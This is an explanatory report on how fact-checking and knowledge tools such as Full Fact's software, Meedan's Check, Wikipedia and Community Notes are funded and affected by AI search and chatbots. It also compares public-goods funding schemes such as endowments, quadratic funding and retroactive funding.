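A tool for writing the labels has fared worse. With Google's backing, Full Fact made a free plugin that lets people add the labels on WordPress, a common program for running websites. Full Fact's *Claim Review Schema* page describes the plugin as open source. It was last updated in August 2020, nearly five years before Google changed its search results, and only about 100 websites use it, according to the index PluginsDB. The plugin may still work on some sites, but Google's support for building it evidently did not lead to regular maintenance, even while Google was showing the labels to millions of people a day.

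### How Check answers questions by message

Fetch is part of Check, an open-source program from the nonprofit Meedan. Fact-checkers and community groups use Check to run tiplines, which are accounts on messaging apps where anyone can ask whether something is true. Tiplines help with rumours in private chats, where fact-checkers can't see them and platforms can't easily label them.

Most tiplines of this kind answer a message in roughly the following way:

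1. Someone sends a claim, such as "I read that illegal logging rose this year".
2. The software turns the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It compares this list with the lists for fact checks that the organisation has already published.
4. If one is close enough, the software sends that fact check back.
5. If none is, the message goes to the staff, grouped with similar ones so they can see which rumours are spreading.
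6. Once the staff have published an answer, the software can send it to everyone who asked.

Real systems use hundreds of numbers for each message, but two are enough to show the comparison. Suppose the logging message becomes (0.8, 0.6), a fact check about logging is (0.6, 0.8), and one about vaccines is (0.6, −0.8). A common method multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results:

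logging: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96

vaccines: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × −0.8) = 0

A score near 1 means the texts are about nearly the same thing, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. If the organisation requires at least 0.9, the sender gets the logging article. The method works even when the two texts share few words or, with a suitable model, are in different languages. Related methods can compare images and recordings.

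If the similarity threshold is too low, people get answers to questions they didn't ask, and if it is too high, staff have to handle messages that an existing article already answers. Even very similar messages can need different answers, for example when one says a flood killed 40 people and another says 400.

According to Meedan's *Check* page, the software ran 58 tiplines in 2025, which served 143,631 people in 34 languages and dialects. The average of about 2,500 people per tipline is tiny compared with Google's audience. But each person had chosen to ask, and many were probably out of reach of an English-language website.

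### Who pays for Check

Grants have paid for much of Check's recent development. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity that funds uses of AI for the public benefit, gave Meedan a grant in December 2023 and later another of $500,000. According to Meedan (2024), the first helped build a way for organisations to share what they collect. The second was for making tiplines more conversational with large language models and adapting them for groups that don't fact-check.

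Both grants paid for something new, which Eghbal found donors to open-source software prefer. They may also have helped keep the existing tiplines running, since the same programmers probably do both jobs. But a tipline needs constant small repairs as messaging apps change their rules and technical connections, and it will still need them after a grant for a new feature ends.

Meedan had also tried a commercial route by setting up a for-profit affiliate, Meedan Labs. It recruited two advisers who had worked at WhatsApp, one of whom wanted fact-checkers to be able to charge for their work across many platforms. In September 2025 Meedan announced that the affiliate had closed and that the nonprofit had taken over all its activities. It gave no reason, so the closure doesn't show that nobody would pay for such a service, though it left Meedan with one fewer way to test demand.

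Check's licence protects its code, and another organisation could run it, but the licence offers less protection against the owners of the messaging apps Check works on. These are WhatsApp, Messenger, Telegram, LINE and Viber, and Meta owns the first two. If Meta raised its charges for automated accounts or stopped allowing them, every tipline on WhatsApp would have to persuade its users to move to another app.

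### What Full Fact sells and what it gives away

Full Fact's AI tools, by contrast, help professional fact-checkers decide what to check. The software collects text from news sites, live television, podcasts and social media, and splits it into sentences. A language model then labels the kind of claim in each sentence, so the software can discard predictions and other claims that nobody can check yet. It sorts the rest by topic and compares them with claims Full Fact has already checked.

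An earlier version of the matching compared sentences numerically, as above, and also checked whether both mentioned the same people, organisations and quantities, which helps with cases like the two flood messages. Full Fact has since added a generative AI model, which is easier to adapt to new languages because it needs far fewer examples to learn from. In 2024 the tools processed 64 million sentences.

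Full Fact owns these main tools and offers other organisations a paid licence to use them. The parts it has opened are much smaller and include the WordPress plugin and the code for a prototype that looks for health misinformation in videos. Full Fact built the prototype with Google and published it as the *Raphael health misinformation project*. Anyone hoping to build on it would need to check its licence first.

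Charging for licences avoids some free riding, but it has raised little money. Full Fact listed £10,822 from sales of its AI tools in 2023. In 2024 it received £93,474, about 3 per cent of its income, from a network of Arab investigative reporters. That year a Google-supported fund gave it almost five times as much to develop the tools, so Google was largely paying for the software.

Most potential customers are fact-checkers with very small budgets, so higher prices would not help much. Peter Erdelyi, a media executive who spoke at the 2026 conference, advised fact-checkers to find richer customers. He suggested monitoring misinformation for insurers and writing guides for pharmacists with misinformed patients. Of 20 organisations he had studied, only two or three survived on donations alone, and most of those were developing paid products that only customers could use. Selling such products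 may be the most realistic way to keep a small organisation open. But a report that only insurers can read is not a public good, so the public benefits only if the profit pays for work that everyone can use.

### How Full Fact lost its largest funder

Google gave Full Fact more than £1 million in 2024, either directly or through funds it supports. That was over a third of the charity's £2.9 million income. In October 2025 Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended all of this funding, by either cancelling it or not renewing it. The charity believed that Google and other large American companies wanted to please the Trump administration, which was hostile to fact-checking. The timing fits that explanation, but Google might have had other reasons for letting some grants end.

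Full Fact had little time to replace a third of its income. Its *Report of the Trustees and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) shows unrestricted reserves of £1.18 million, enough for 4.1 months of spending. The trustees had set a target of four to six months, partly to allow time to replace a grant that ended. Polis had enough for 45 months at about the same time, although its income was far less regular.

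Full Fact's total income rose slightly in 2025, to £3.05 million, despite the loss of Google's funding, because some of Google's money had already arrived and other funders gave more. The Peter Samuel Charitable Trust increased its gift from £25,000 to £210,000. But Full Fact had to plan for 2026 without Google, and at the end of 2025 it cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff. It kept its fact-checking, technology and policy teams but expected each to do less. Frankel told Tobitt that Full Fact was probably producing fewer fact checks than a year earlier.

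Individual donors could replace only part of the money. In 2025, roughly 5,000 people gave Full Fact about £427,000, including tax relief on their gifts, an average of about £85 each. At that average, Full Fact would need nearly 12,000 more donors to make up £1 million, which would more than triple the number it has. Wikipedia can raise money from small gifts because it reaches a far larger audience than Full Fact, whose website had about 4 million visitors in the year.

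The largest new grant Full Fact had announced by June 2026 was £400,000 from the McGovern Foundation, which also supports Check. It pays for the first year of a project to measure how accurate and reliable large language models are. The grant will keep some skilled people employed, but it also gives them new work. Two of the field's main software makers now rely on the same foundation, so a change in its priorities could hurt both.

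Full Fact also still depends on Meta, whose fact-checking programme paid it £342,712 in 2025, about 11 per cent of its income. If Meta ended the programme in Britain, Full Fact would lose both that money and its labels on Facebook posts.

The tools are still running, but with fewer users. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) reports that 45 organisations in 26 countries used them in 2024, and 29 in 14 countries in 2025, but it does not explain the drop. Google's withdrawal is unlikely to be the whole cause, since Full Fact didn't announce it until October. The end of the Arab network's contract could account for much of the drop. The network bought licences in 2024 but is missing from the list of large funders for 2025, and Full Fact had introduced the tools to 25 Arabic-speaking organisations.

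### Standard, code, service or staff

| | What it lost | Standard or code | Service | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimReview | Google's display | The standard is open and still in use | Search results no longer highlight the verdicts | It has none of its own, and fact-checkers add the labels |
| Check | Its for-profit affiliate | Open source | 58 tiplines in 2025 | Employed by the nonprofit |
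| Full Fact's AI tools | Over £1 million a year from Google | Mostly closed, and owned by the charity | Running, with fewer users | The charity cut about a quarter of its posts |
| Logically | Contracts with Meta and TikTok | Closed, and sold to Kreatur | Kept for customers, while the public fact checks ended | More than 50 jobs kept, from a peak of 200 |

ClaimReview was the easiest to keep because a standard costs almost nothing to maintain once people have agreed on it. Fact-checkers can go on adding labels for years without a server or a budget. But it also lost the most readers, because Google had supplied nearly all of them. Similarly, Meta's American partners could still publish their articles after the programme ended, but they could no longer attach them to the posts they were about. A foundation can replace a platform's grant, but it can't restore fact-checks to their place in Google's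 results or under Facebook posts.

Open code has so far done less to keep these tools working than steady employment for the people who maintain them. Logically's closed software survived because it had paying customers and a buyer, while Full Fact's open plugin went without updates for years. The licence would matter much more if one of these organisations shut down entirely. Check's users could then hire someone to run a copy, because its code is open. The 29 organisations that use Full Fact's tools would depend on whoever acquired them, and a commercial buyer might drop the smallest organisations or charge more than they could pay.

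Full Fact could reduce that risk by promising to release the code if it ever shuts down. It would lose no licence fees while it operates. The code alone would not be enough, because the tools also need servers, constant feeds of news and broadcasts, and people who know how to adjust the models for each language. Several fact-checkers would have to share those costs, which would be easier to arrange before a closure than after.

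## Is AI drawing readers and volunteers away?

Fact-checkers lost readers when Google changed its results page, and Wikipedia's supporters fear that AI will draw readers away from the encyclopedia too. AI systems use Wikipedia's articles to answer questions, so fewer people need to visit the site. With fewer visitors, Wikipedia would recruit fewer volunteers and donors, and its articles would get worse, as would the AI answers that rely on them. The Wikimedia Foundation gave the same warning about volunteers and donors in October 2025, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

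There is good evidence that AI has reduced visits. The evidence that it has reduced editing or donations is much weaker.

### What search summaries did to visits

The most careful estimate comes from *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), which studied AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google puts above its search links. Google made these standard for American users in May 2024 but did not bring them to the European Union until March 2025. In the months between, many readers of English Wikipedia saw the summaries while most readers of the German and French editions did not.

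The researchers took about half a million English articles that also exist in German, and a similar number that also exist in French. They compared how many visits each language version received directly from search engines every month from December 2023 to December 2024.

Suppose an article on volcanoes got 1,000 search visits a month in English and 200 in German before AI Overviews arrived, and 855 and 180 afterwards. The German version lost 10 per cent, so the English one would probably have fallen to 900 without AI Overviews. The estimated effect of AI Overviews is the difference between 900 and 855, a 5 per cent drop.

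Across all the articles, English search visits fell by 5.45 per cent relative to German and 4.82 per cent relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. Pew Research Center puts Wikipedia's human page views at about 508 million a day over the past decade, half of them in English, so the loss is a little over 1 per cent of English Wikipedia's usual traffic. The true loss is probably larger, because readers who never arrive also don't click through to other articles.

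The method works only if the English and German figures would have moved together without AI Overviews. The researchers checked this by pretending that the summaries had arrived in March 2024, and found no significant drop. They also calculated that the result would become uncertain if, for other reasons, English had drifted from German each month by about 40 per cent of the largest monthly drift seen beforehand, or from French by about 35 per cent, which is a moderate margin. The data include no earlier summer, so they can't show whether English traffic usually falls more than German when American schools close.

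The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. Against Japanese articles over a shorter period, the fall was 16.5 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, compared total page views with those of four other languages and estimated 15 per cent. German and French readers probably have habits more like those of English readers, so 5 per cent is the better estimate, but it is much more certain that there was a fall than how large it was.

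### Google's objection

*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Referral counts are imperfect because some browsers and apps don't identify the site a visitor came from. But this would distort the result only if it became more common among English readers than among German and French ones at about the time AI summaries arrived.

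More broadly, Google argues in its defence that AI makes people search more and sends websites better visitors. Its head of search wrote that the company still sends "billions of clicks to the web every day" (Reid, 2025, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*). Even if that is true, Wikipedia could be losing visits, because the clicks may be going to shops or videos.

Experiments have also contradicted the defence. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes a field experiment by the economists Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, in which AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40 per cent and users found their searches no better or easier. Radsch works for a group that campaigns against monopolies, but she did not run the experiment. The visitors who still clicked were no more valuable. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern,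 2026) reports no measurable difference in how long they stayed or how often they went back to searching.

Estimates of a 40 per cent fall and a 5 per cent fall can both be right. The Washington study's 5 per cent is an average over all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from countries without AI Overviews and from searches that produced no summary. The study cites audits that found summaries on about 18 per cent of searches. If all the lost visits came from that share, those searches sent Wikipedia about 28 per cent fewer readers. The share of searches with summaries also varies greatly by type of search. In March and April 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found summaries on 13.7 per cent of trending searches but 64.7 per cent of searches phrased as questions, which are the kind an encyclopedia tends to answer.

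Being cited in Google's summaries doesn't make up for the lost visits. Wikipedia is one of the three sites they cite most, but Pew Research Center found that people clicked a link in a summary on only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

In December 2026, Google started showing website owners how many clicks they get from its AI features, according to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). The Foundation could publish its figures, which would show how many readers the summaries send, but not how many they keep away.

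### What Wikimedia's own counts show

The Foundation's own figures cover every language and every cause of lost traffic. For much of 2025, they seemed to show that human readership was holding up. Then staff noticed unusually heavy traffic from Brazil in May. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, the visitors were bots designed to look like people.

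The Foundation used improved bot detection to recount the traffic from March to August 2025 and found about 8 per cent fewer human page views than in the same months of 2024, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*. Marshall Miller, a product director at the Foundation, blamed AI search and people's growing use of social platforms to find information.

Such counts are difficult because there are so many bots. Pew's figures include more than 88 billion automated views in 2025, and those are only the ones the Foundation recognised. The reports of the recount mention only 2025. If disguised bots were already being counted as people in 2024, that year's figure was too high and the real fall was smaller than 8 per cent.

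The 8 per cent can't simply be added to the Washington study's 5 per cent, or treated as a second measurement of it. AI Overviews reached all American users in May 2024, so most of the 2024 months in the Foundation's comparison already included their early effect. The later fall would have to come from something newer, such as the spread of summaries to more searches and countries, wider use of chatbots, or social video. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

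### Have editors and donors left?

Studies of the period just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 found little sign that Wikipedia editors were leaving. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared the number of editors in many language editions before and after the release. The difference was statistically significant in only five. ChatGPT was available in countries that speak two of those languages, Arabic and Italian, but not in countries that speak the other three, Russian, Uzbek and Vietnamese, which served as comparisons. Changes in both groups suggest that something other than ChatGPT was responsible.

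Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked for subtler effects by sorting articles by how closely they resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject. If the chatbot was replacing Wikipedia, the articles most like its answers should have been harmed most. Among articles up to six months old, editing of the similar ones hardly changed, while editing of the dissimilar ones rose. ChatGPT may have prevented an increase in editing of the similar articles, or something else may have made the dissimilar ones more popular.

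These results are reassuring about 2023 but are weaker evidence about 2026. Relatively few people used chatbots in 2023, and the UCLA Anderson Review notes that the sites AI obviously hurt were ones like Stack Overflow, where programmers ask questions, and the homework service Chegg. Their users were among the first to adopt AI. Google's AI summaries, by contrast, appear whether or not a person has asked for them.

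More recent counts at least rule out a collapse in volunteer numbers. The Foundation counted about 277,000 volunteers in 2024, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports more than 250,000 monthly editors for 2026. The counts may use different definitions, so the gap isn't evidence of a decline.

There is older evidence that editors care about having an audience. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite work by the economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu on Chinese Wikipedia, which the authorities in mainland China blocked in 2005. Editors elsewhere could still contribute, but they contributed about 43 per cent less. They had suddenly lost a large share of their readers and many of their fellow editors, so the result can't be scaled down to predict the effect of a gradual 8 per cent fall.

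AI could also discourage volunteers without drawing readers away. Khattar and Kostakis (2026) argue in *Mining the commons* that AI companies have broken an unwritten bargain, because editors cannot let the public use their work without also letting companies use it. They offer no data on whether editors have left for this reason.

Donations had not fallen noticeably by mid-2026. The Foundation's revenue reached a record in 2024–25 and stayed about the same the following year, even though fewer people were seeing its banners. It may have asked for money more effectively, or its remaining readers may be the ones most likely to give. If donations eventually fell by 8 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $15 million a year. It could cover the shortfall from its investments for more than a decade, so the loss of volunteers is the more serious risk.

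### Did Grok pull people away from Community Notes?

Grok, X's chatbot, competes with Community Notes more directly than any chatbot competes with Wikipedia. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true.

Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found 447,083 posts asking Grok to check a claim between March and September 2025, according to Indicator. Including other wordings and requests to Perplexity, another AI tool, they estimated the total at nearly 1.4 million. They also found that people proposed substantially fewer Community Notes after Grok arrived. They suspected that AI was replacing notes to some extent, but said they could not establish the cause from their data.

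Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tried to measure the effect in *From Notes to Bots*. They used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it, then compared the projection with what happened in the three months after. Requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings were all significantly lower than projected.

A projected trend is weaker evidence than an experiment because the projection may be wrong. If volunteers wrote 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 notes in the three months before a launch, a straight line would predict 1,300, 1,400 and 1,500 for the next three. If they then wrote 1,200 each month, the projection would show a shortfall of 600 notes, although output never fell. In an experiment, X would have given Grok to a random half of its users, and whatever else happened in those months would have affected both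 halves. Even the Wikipedia study had German and French readers for comparison, but Zhou and Hou's projection had no such group.

Other events may also have affected Community Notes activity around the launch. The three months before it included a presidential inauguration and Meta's announcement that it would copy Community Notes, either of which could have raised activity temporarily. X had finished opening the programme to new countries in late 2024, so it could no longer grow by adding them. The share of notes reaching the public was also falling well before anyone could ask Grok. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues describe a short failure in May 2025, during the three months after the launch, when notes disappeared from X altogether and the number of contributors dropped to 57 per cent of its usual level. AI note writers did not start until September, so they can't explain Zhou and Hou's result,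 but they complicate any longer comparison.

Two other studies found little overlap between the posts users ask Grok about and those that receive Community Notes. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that 84.4 per cent had no note, not even a rejected one. Only 968 had a note on display. Grok usually replied within a minute, while the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. *Asking Grok* (2026) concluded that the chatbot complements notes more than it replaces them.

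Grok is clearly reaching posts that the volunteers miss. But the small overlap between the posts they each cover doesn't prove that Grok has no effect on the volunteers. Some of the posts Grok covered might have had notes if people had requested or written them instead of asking Grok. Grok most likely took some activity from a programme that was already losing volunteers, but nobody can yet say how much.

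When Grok replaces a note, readers are less likely to get a source. Only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers in *Fact-check?* named a source or gave a link, whereas notes usually do. A note also needs approval from people who tend to disagree before it is published, while X's software produces Grok's answers without that approval.

### How quickly a community would shrink

A simple model shows what a loss of readers might do to a community of volunteers. Suppose 20 per cent of contributors leave each year and 20,000 new ones join:

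next year's contributors = 0.8 × this year's contributors + 20,000

The community settles at 100,000, because at that size the 20,000 who leave match the 20,000 who join. Now suppose readership falls by 8 per cent and recruitment falls with it, to 18,400 a year. The community drifts down to 18,400 ÷ 0.2 = 92,000. After *t* years it has:

92,000 + 8,000 × 0.8^*t*

That gives about 96,100 members after three years, a loss of less than 4 per cent and only about half the eventual decline. This delay makes the studies of editing hard to interpret. Even if AI were drawing readers away and fewer were becoming editors as a result, the number of editors would hardly have changed yet, and ordinary variation could hide the difference.

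The first column of figures below shows this case. The other two change one assumption each.

| Years later | Recruitment falls 8% once | Recruitment falls 8% every year | Recruitment falls 8% once, and 22% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98,400 | 98,400 | 96,400 |
| 3 | 96,100 | 92,100 | 91,400 |
| 10 | 92,900 | 60,900 | 85,000 |

A project can survive a single fall in readership, but not one that repeats every year. Keeping existing volunteers matters as much as finding new ones. Raising the share who leave from 20 to 22 per cent would shrink the community by about 9 per cent in the long run, even if recruitment stayed the same.

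The model assumes that recruitment falls in proportion to visits. That may be too pessimistic, since someone who wants only a date or a definition would probably not have become an editor anyway. The April version of the Washington paper found the largest losses in articles about culture and much smaller ones in science and technology, so recruitment could also fall more in some subjects than in others.

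It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave, which is wrong for Community Notes. Of the people who wrote their first note in early 2023, 54 per cent had stopped a year later, but only 37 per cent of those who remained stopped in the following year. A shortage of recruits affects a community with such rapid turnover almost at once, but might take a decade to affect Wikipedia.

Finally, the model counts all contributors equally, although a small minority of Community Notes authors write a large share of the helpful notes. Losing a few hundred of these authors would do more harm than losing thousands who each write one note and leave.

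### Work that AI adds and saves

Volunteers' workload matters as well as their number, and AI can increase it. Anyone can now generate a plausible encyclopedia article in a minute, but an editor may need an hour to discover that its references don't support it or don't exist. In response, English Wikipedia's editors decided in August 2025 to let administrators immediately delete pages that a language model had plainly written and nobody had checked, many of which had previously required a week of discussion. A March 2026 ban on AI-generated text gives editors a clear reason to remove it, but they still have to find it.

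AI also saves volunteers work. Since 2010, ClueBot NG has used machine learning to undo obvious vandalism on English Wikipedia, usually before anyone sees it. Newer models can read a cited source and flag sentences it doesn't support, which is useful on popular articles that volunteers tend to avoid. On X, AI-written notes have taken less of raters' time per published note than human-written ones, but the savings depend on the bot. The Columbia Journalism Review found that the quality of AI-written notes varied a lot depending on how developers had built the bots.

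AI's effects on workload could easily outweigh the loss of recruits. In the third year of the model's basic case, the community is smaller, so each remaining contributor has about 4 per cent more work than at the start if the total workload stays the same. That figure rises to 14 per cent if AI-written text adds a tenth to the total workload, whereas each contributor has 6 per cent less work than at the start if AI tools remove a tenth.

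### Would the AI answers get worse?

If volunteers did become scarce, the existing articles would remain, and AI companies already have copies. Updates would suffer first, such as recording a new election result or a withdrawn medical study. AI systems can look up much of this in the news or official sources. They would have more trouble replacing the arguments in which editors decide which sources to trust and how to describe a dispute fairly.

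Damage to Wikipedia would also affect other tools. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues point out that Community Notes often rely on Wikipedia, news organisations and professional fact-checkers. Mistakes on Wikipedia could also last longer, because people who see them in a search summary may never open the article, where they could correct them for everyone.

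## Which other ways of funding public goods could work here?

A website could lose donations if AI answers keep readers away, and smaller tools such as Polis and Check never raised much from their users. Economists, programmers and governments have tried several other ways to pay for public goods. These differ mainly in who chooses the projects and who bears the loss when a project fails.

### What an endowment would cost

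To work out how large an endowment a tool needs, divide its yearly cost by the share of the fund that trustees can safely spend each year. For a tool that costs $400,000 a year and a payout of 4 per cent:

$400,000 ÷ 0.04 = $10 million

A 5 per cent payout would reduce the endowment needed to $8 million, but inflation and bad years would be more likely to erode the principal. Polis would need about $13.7 million to cover its 2024 spending with a 4 per cent payout. The $2.08 million it held at the end of that year would yield only $83,000 a year.

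Raising sums of this size is possible. Open Philanthropy's three grants for developing Metaculus totalled $11.25 million. Invested at 4 per cent, that money would have paid about $450,000 a year indefinitely, but Metaculus would have had far less to spend on new software at the time.

An endowment protects a tool from a funder who loses interest, because the donor has already handed over the money. The main objection is that it ties up a lot of money to pay for a little work each year. A fund that only has to last ten years can spend its principal as well as its returns. If it earns 4 per cent after inflation, it needs:

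$400,000 × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $3.2 million

A donor with $10 million could therefore guarantee three tools ten years of funding each instead of supporting one forever. That may be the better choice when AI can make part of a tool's work obsolete within a year or two, as it did for short-range forecasting.

Endowments can also fall short. If the $10 million lost a fifth of its value, a 4 per cent payout would drop to $320,000, and the tool might lose an engineer. Trustees who no longer have to raise money also have less reason to listen to users.

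### How quadratic funding multiplies small gifts

Quadratic funding uses a sponsor's money to top up small donations, and gives the largest top-ups to projects with many supporters. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed the formula. Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared public ledger, with its own currency. A project receives the square of the summed square roots of its contributions:

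total = (√gift 1 + √gift 2 + √gift 3 + …)²

If ten people give $1 each, the square roots of their donations add up to 10, and the project gets the square of that, $100. The donors pay $10 and the sponsor adds $90. If one person gives $10, the project gets (√10)², which is $10, so the sponsor adds nothing.

The formula addresses Olson's free-rider problem. Suppose each of the ten donors gains 10 cents from every extra dollar the project has. Without a match, a donor who gives a dollar gets back only 10 cents of benefit, so she keeps the dollar. With the match, each extra cent she gives adds about ten cents to the project, which is worth about one cent to her, so she roughly breaks even.

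More generally, a selfish donor gives until her own benefit from one more dollar of funding equals the square root of her gift divided by the sum of the square roots of everyone's gifts. Across all donors, these fractions add up to 1. The donors therefore stop at the efficient amount of funding, where another dollar would bring them a total of one dollar in benefit.

This result depends on a sponsor who can pay the full match, however large. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) points out that the match grows with the square of the number of donors. A thousand people giving $1 each would require a match of $999,000, and a million people would require almost $1 trillion.

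In practice, sponsors set a fixed sum and divide it in proportion to what the formula would have paid. Projects therefore compete for the money, as *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) explains. Suppose two projects each have ten $1 donors and share a $60 pool, so each gets $30. If the first project finds ten more $1 donors, the formula gives a match of $380 for the first and $90 for the second. The first now gets about $49 and the second about $11, even though the second still has ten donors.

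### Fake accounts and friends

Because the formula favors projects with more donors, it also rewards a donor for pretending to be several people. A donor who splits $10 among ten fake accounts gets $100 for her project instead of $10. Buterin and colleagues warned that without fraud control the scheme would become "a money pump for the first fraudster". They calculated that even if the sponsor cut the match to a tenth, someone posing as 20 people could double her money.

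Quadratic voting, which counts the square root of each voter's tokens, is also vulnerable to fake accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replayed past votes at five cryptocurrency organisations and found that fake accounts made it more than 1,000 times cheaper to match the honest voters' voting power.

Gitcoin has run the longest test of quadratic funding, which it uses mostly to support open-source software for Ethereum. Gitcoin (2026) says its grants programme has distributed more than $60 million. It put the cost of fraud in two early rounds at 6.6 and then 2.1 per cent of the matching money.

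Fake accounts were a much larger problem by 2022. The *GR14 Governance Brief* reports that Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors as fake and cancelled their effect on the match, which kept about $879,000 from going to the wrong projects. Many of the people behind these accounts hoped that the projects would later give free tokens to everyone who had donated, and weren't trying to steal the match.

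However, checks of a random sample suggested that only about 9,900 of the contributors were fake. If that is right, Gitcoin silenced at least 6,000 genuine donors. It had recently cut its manual checks from 12,000 accounts to 3,000, which saved $10,000 to $15,000.

Stricter identity checks have a similar drawback. After the October 2025 round, the co-founder of a project called Recon complained that it ranked fifth for donations but 28th for matching funds. The organisers replied that only nine of its donations had qualified, and that four of those came from people who had given to no other project, according to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025).

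Real people can also get more than their share by coordinating. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that the original formula gives a project too much if its donors care about one another's benefit as well as their own. A large, friendly community can then drain the pool without breaking any rules. Six of eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds said the formula favoured popular projects too heavily.

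The three researchers revised the formula to reward support from different groups. The new version compares groups two at a time, leaving out anyone who belongs to both. If each group gives $8, the pair adds √(8 × 8), or $8, to the project's match. If one group gives all $16, the pair adds √(16 × 0), or nothing. The organisers then scale the result to fit the pool. At Gitcoin, the groups consist of people who donated to the same projects.

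This is close to the bridging-based ranking in Community Notes and has a similar drawback. A fact-checker trusted by only one political camp would get little matching money, no matter how accurate its work was. One manager also objected that the revised formula penalises donors who independently decide to support the same good projects.

Organisers used the new formula, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction in late 2023. All eight managers interviewed thought it distributed money better, though half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. The interviews were few, and the researchers were evaluating their own design. The organisers' choice of the new formula over the old one is stronger evidence that it helped.

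### Where Gitcoin's money came from

Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* compares three successive rounds.

| Round | Matching money | Gifts from donors | Donors | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $1,518,000 | $295,000 | 28,190 | 496 |
| April 2025 | $600,000 | $95,000 | 9,991 | 235 |
| October 2025 | $300,000 | $37,000 | 1,286 | 64 |

The number of donors fell by 95 per cent in a year. The later rounds covered fewer kinds of project, which explains some of the drop, but the retrospective also mentions donor fatigue and a wider slowdown in this sort of funding.

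Sponsors supplied between 84 and 89 per cent of the money in these rounds, so quadratic funding mostly divided money they had already committed and brought in much less new money. In October 2025, the average project received about $5,300, roughly a hundredth of what Polis spends in a year.

Limits on each project's match further weakened the link between support and money. Ten software projects reached a $10,000 limit in that round. Based on the matching per donor reported in the results, one of them had about 600 donors and another had 29.

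Gitcoin has also struggled to pay for its own software. It closed its main development unit in April 2025, partly because it saw no realistic path to profit, according to The Block's *Ethereum public goods funding protocol Gitcoin winding down its software division* (2025). At the start of 2026, Gitcoin had about $20 million left, enough to last four to seven years. A draft plan by Mathilda DV.eth (2026), in *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*, proposed replacing the large rounds with smaller campaigns funded by investment returns and partners, so that Gitcoin would stop drawing down its matching pool.

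In June, Gitcoin published a proposal to help society cope with AI, including by protecting shared truth. Epistemic tools could fall within its scope, but the post is presented as a personal view, not a commitment.

Quadratic funding would suit a foundation that has decided to spend, say, $1 million on epistemic tools and wants users to help divide it. The foundation would have to exclude Wikipedia, whose millions of donors would otherwise direct nearly all the money to it. It would also need to verify people's identities without putting off the ordinary users whose opinions it wants.

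### Paying for tools after they prove useful

Retroactive funding pays for work that has already helped people. Its supporters argue that it is easier to judge what was useful than to predict what will be useful. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, runs the largest programme. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman et al., 2025) reports that the programme had distributed over $100 million by August 2025 and earmarked another $1.3 billion. Optimism pays in its own token, OP, so the value of future rewards depends on the token's price.

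Under this system, developers bear the early risk. Suppose a tool costs $100,000 to build and has a one-in-four chance of proving useful. The reward for success has to be $400,000 for the developer to break even on average, and the developer still needs $100,000 before anyone knows the result. A developer without savings can't take part unless someone else funds the work upfront.

Early backers could fill that gap in exchange for a share of any later reward. The Belfer Center's *Fostering a Digital Commons*, a 2023 explainer co-written by a Gitcoin co-founder, describes one possible tool, a tradable certificate called a hypercert. Each certificate records a claim about the good done by a particular piece of work, and backers could buy it hoping its value will rise. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, discusses a related idea,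 in which funders would stake money on their choices and lose it if the projects did little good.

Backers will fund risky projects only if big successes pay well. A backer whose projects fail nine times out of ten needs the tenth to repay ten times its cost to break even. Optimism's third round, in late 2023, did not reward big successes much more than ordinary work. It divided 30 million OP among 501 recipients, according to LXDAO, and Cuesta Cañada (2024) reports in *RetroPGF 3* that recipients in the top 1 per cent got only about six times as much as the typical one.

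The judging was also difficult. Optimism asked 145 selected voters to assess 643 candidates, and many of them felt overwhelmed. Applicants reported their own achievements in different ways, which made them hard to compare. A project needed votes from at least 17 people to receive any funding, so applicants lobbied the voters with private messages. Several voters complained that it was a popularity contest, as Gitcoin's managers had about quadratic funding.

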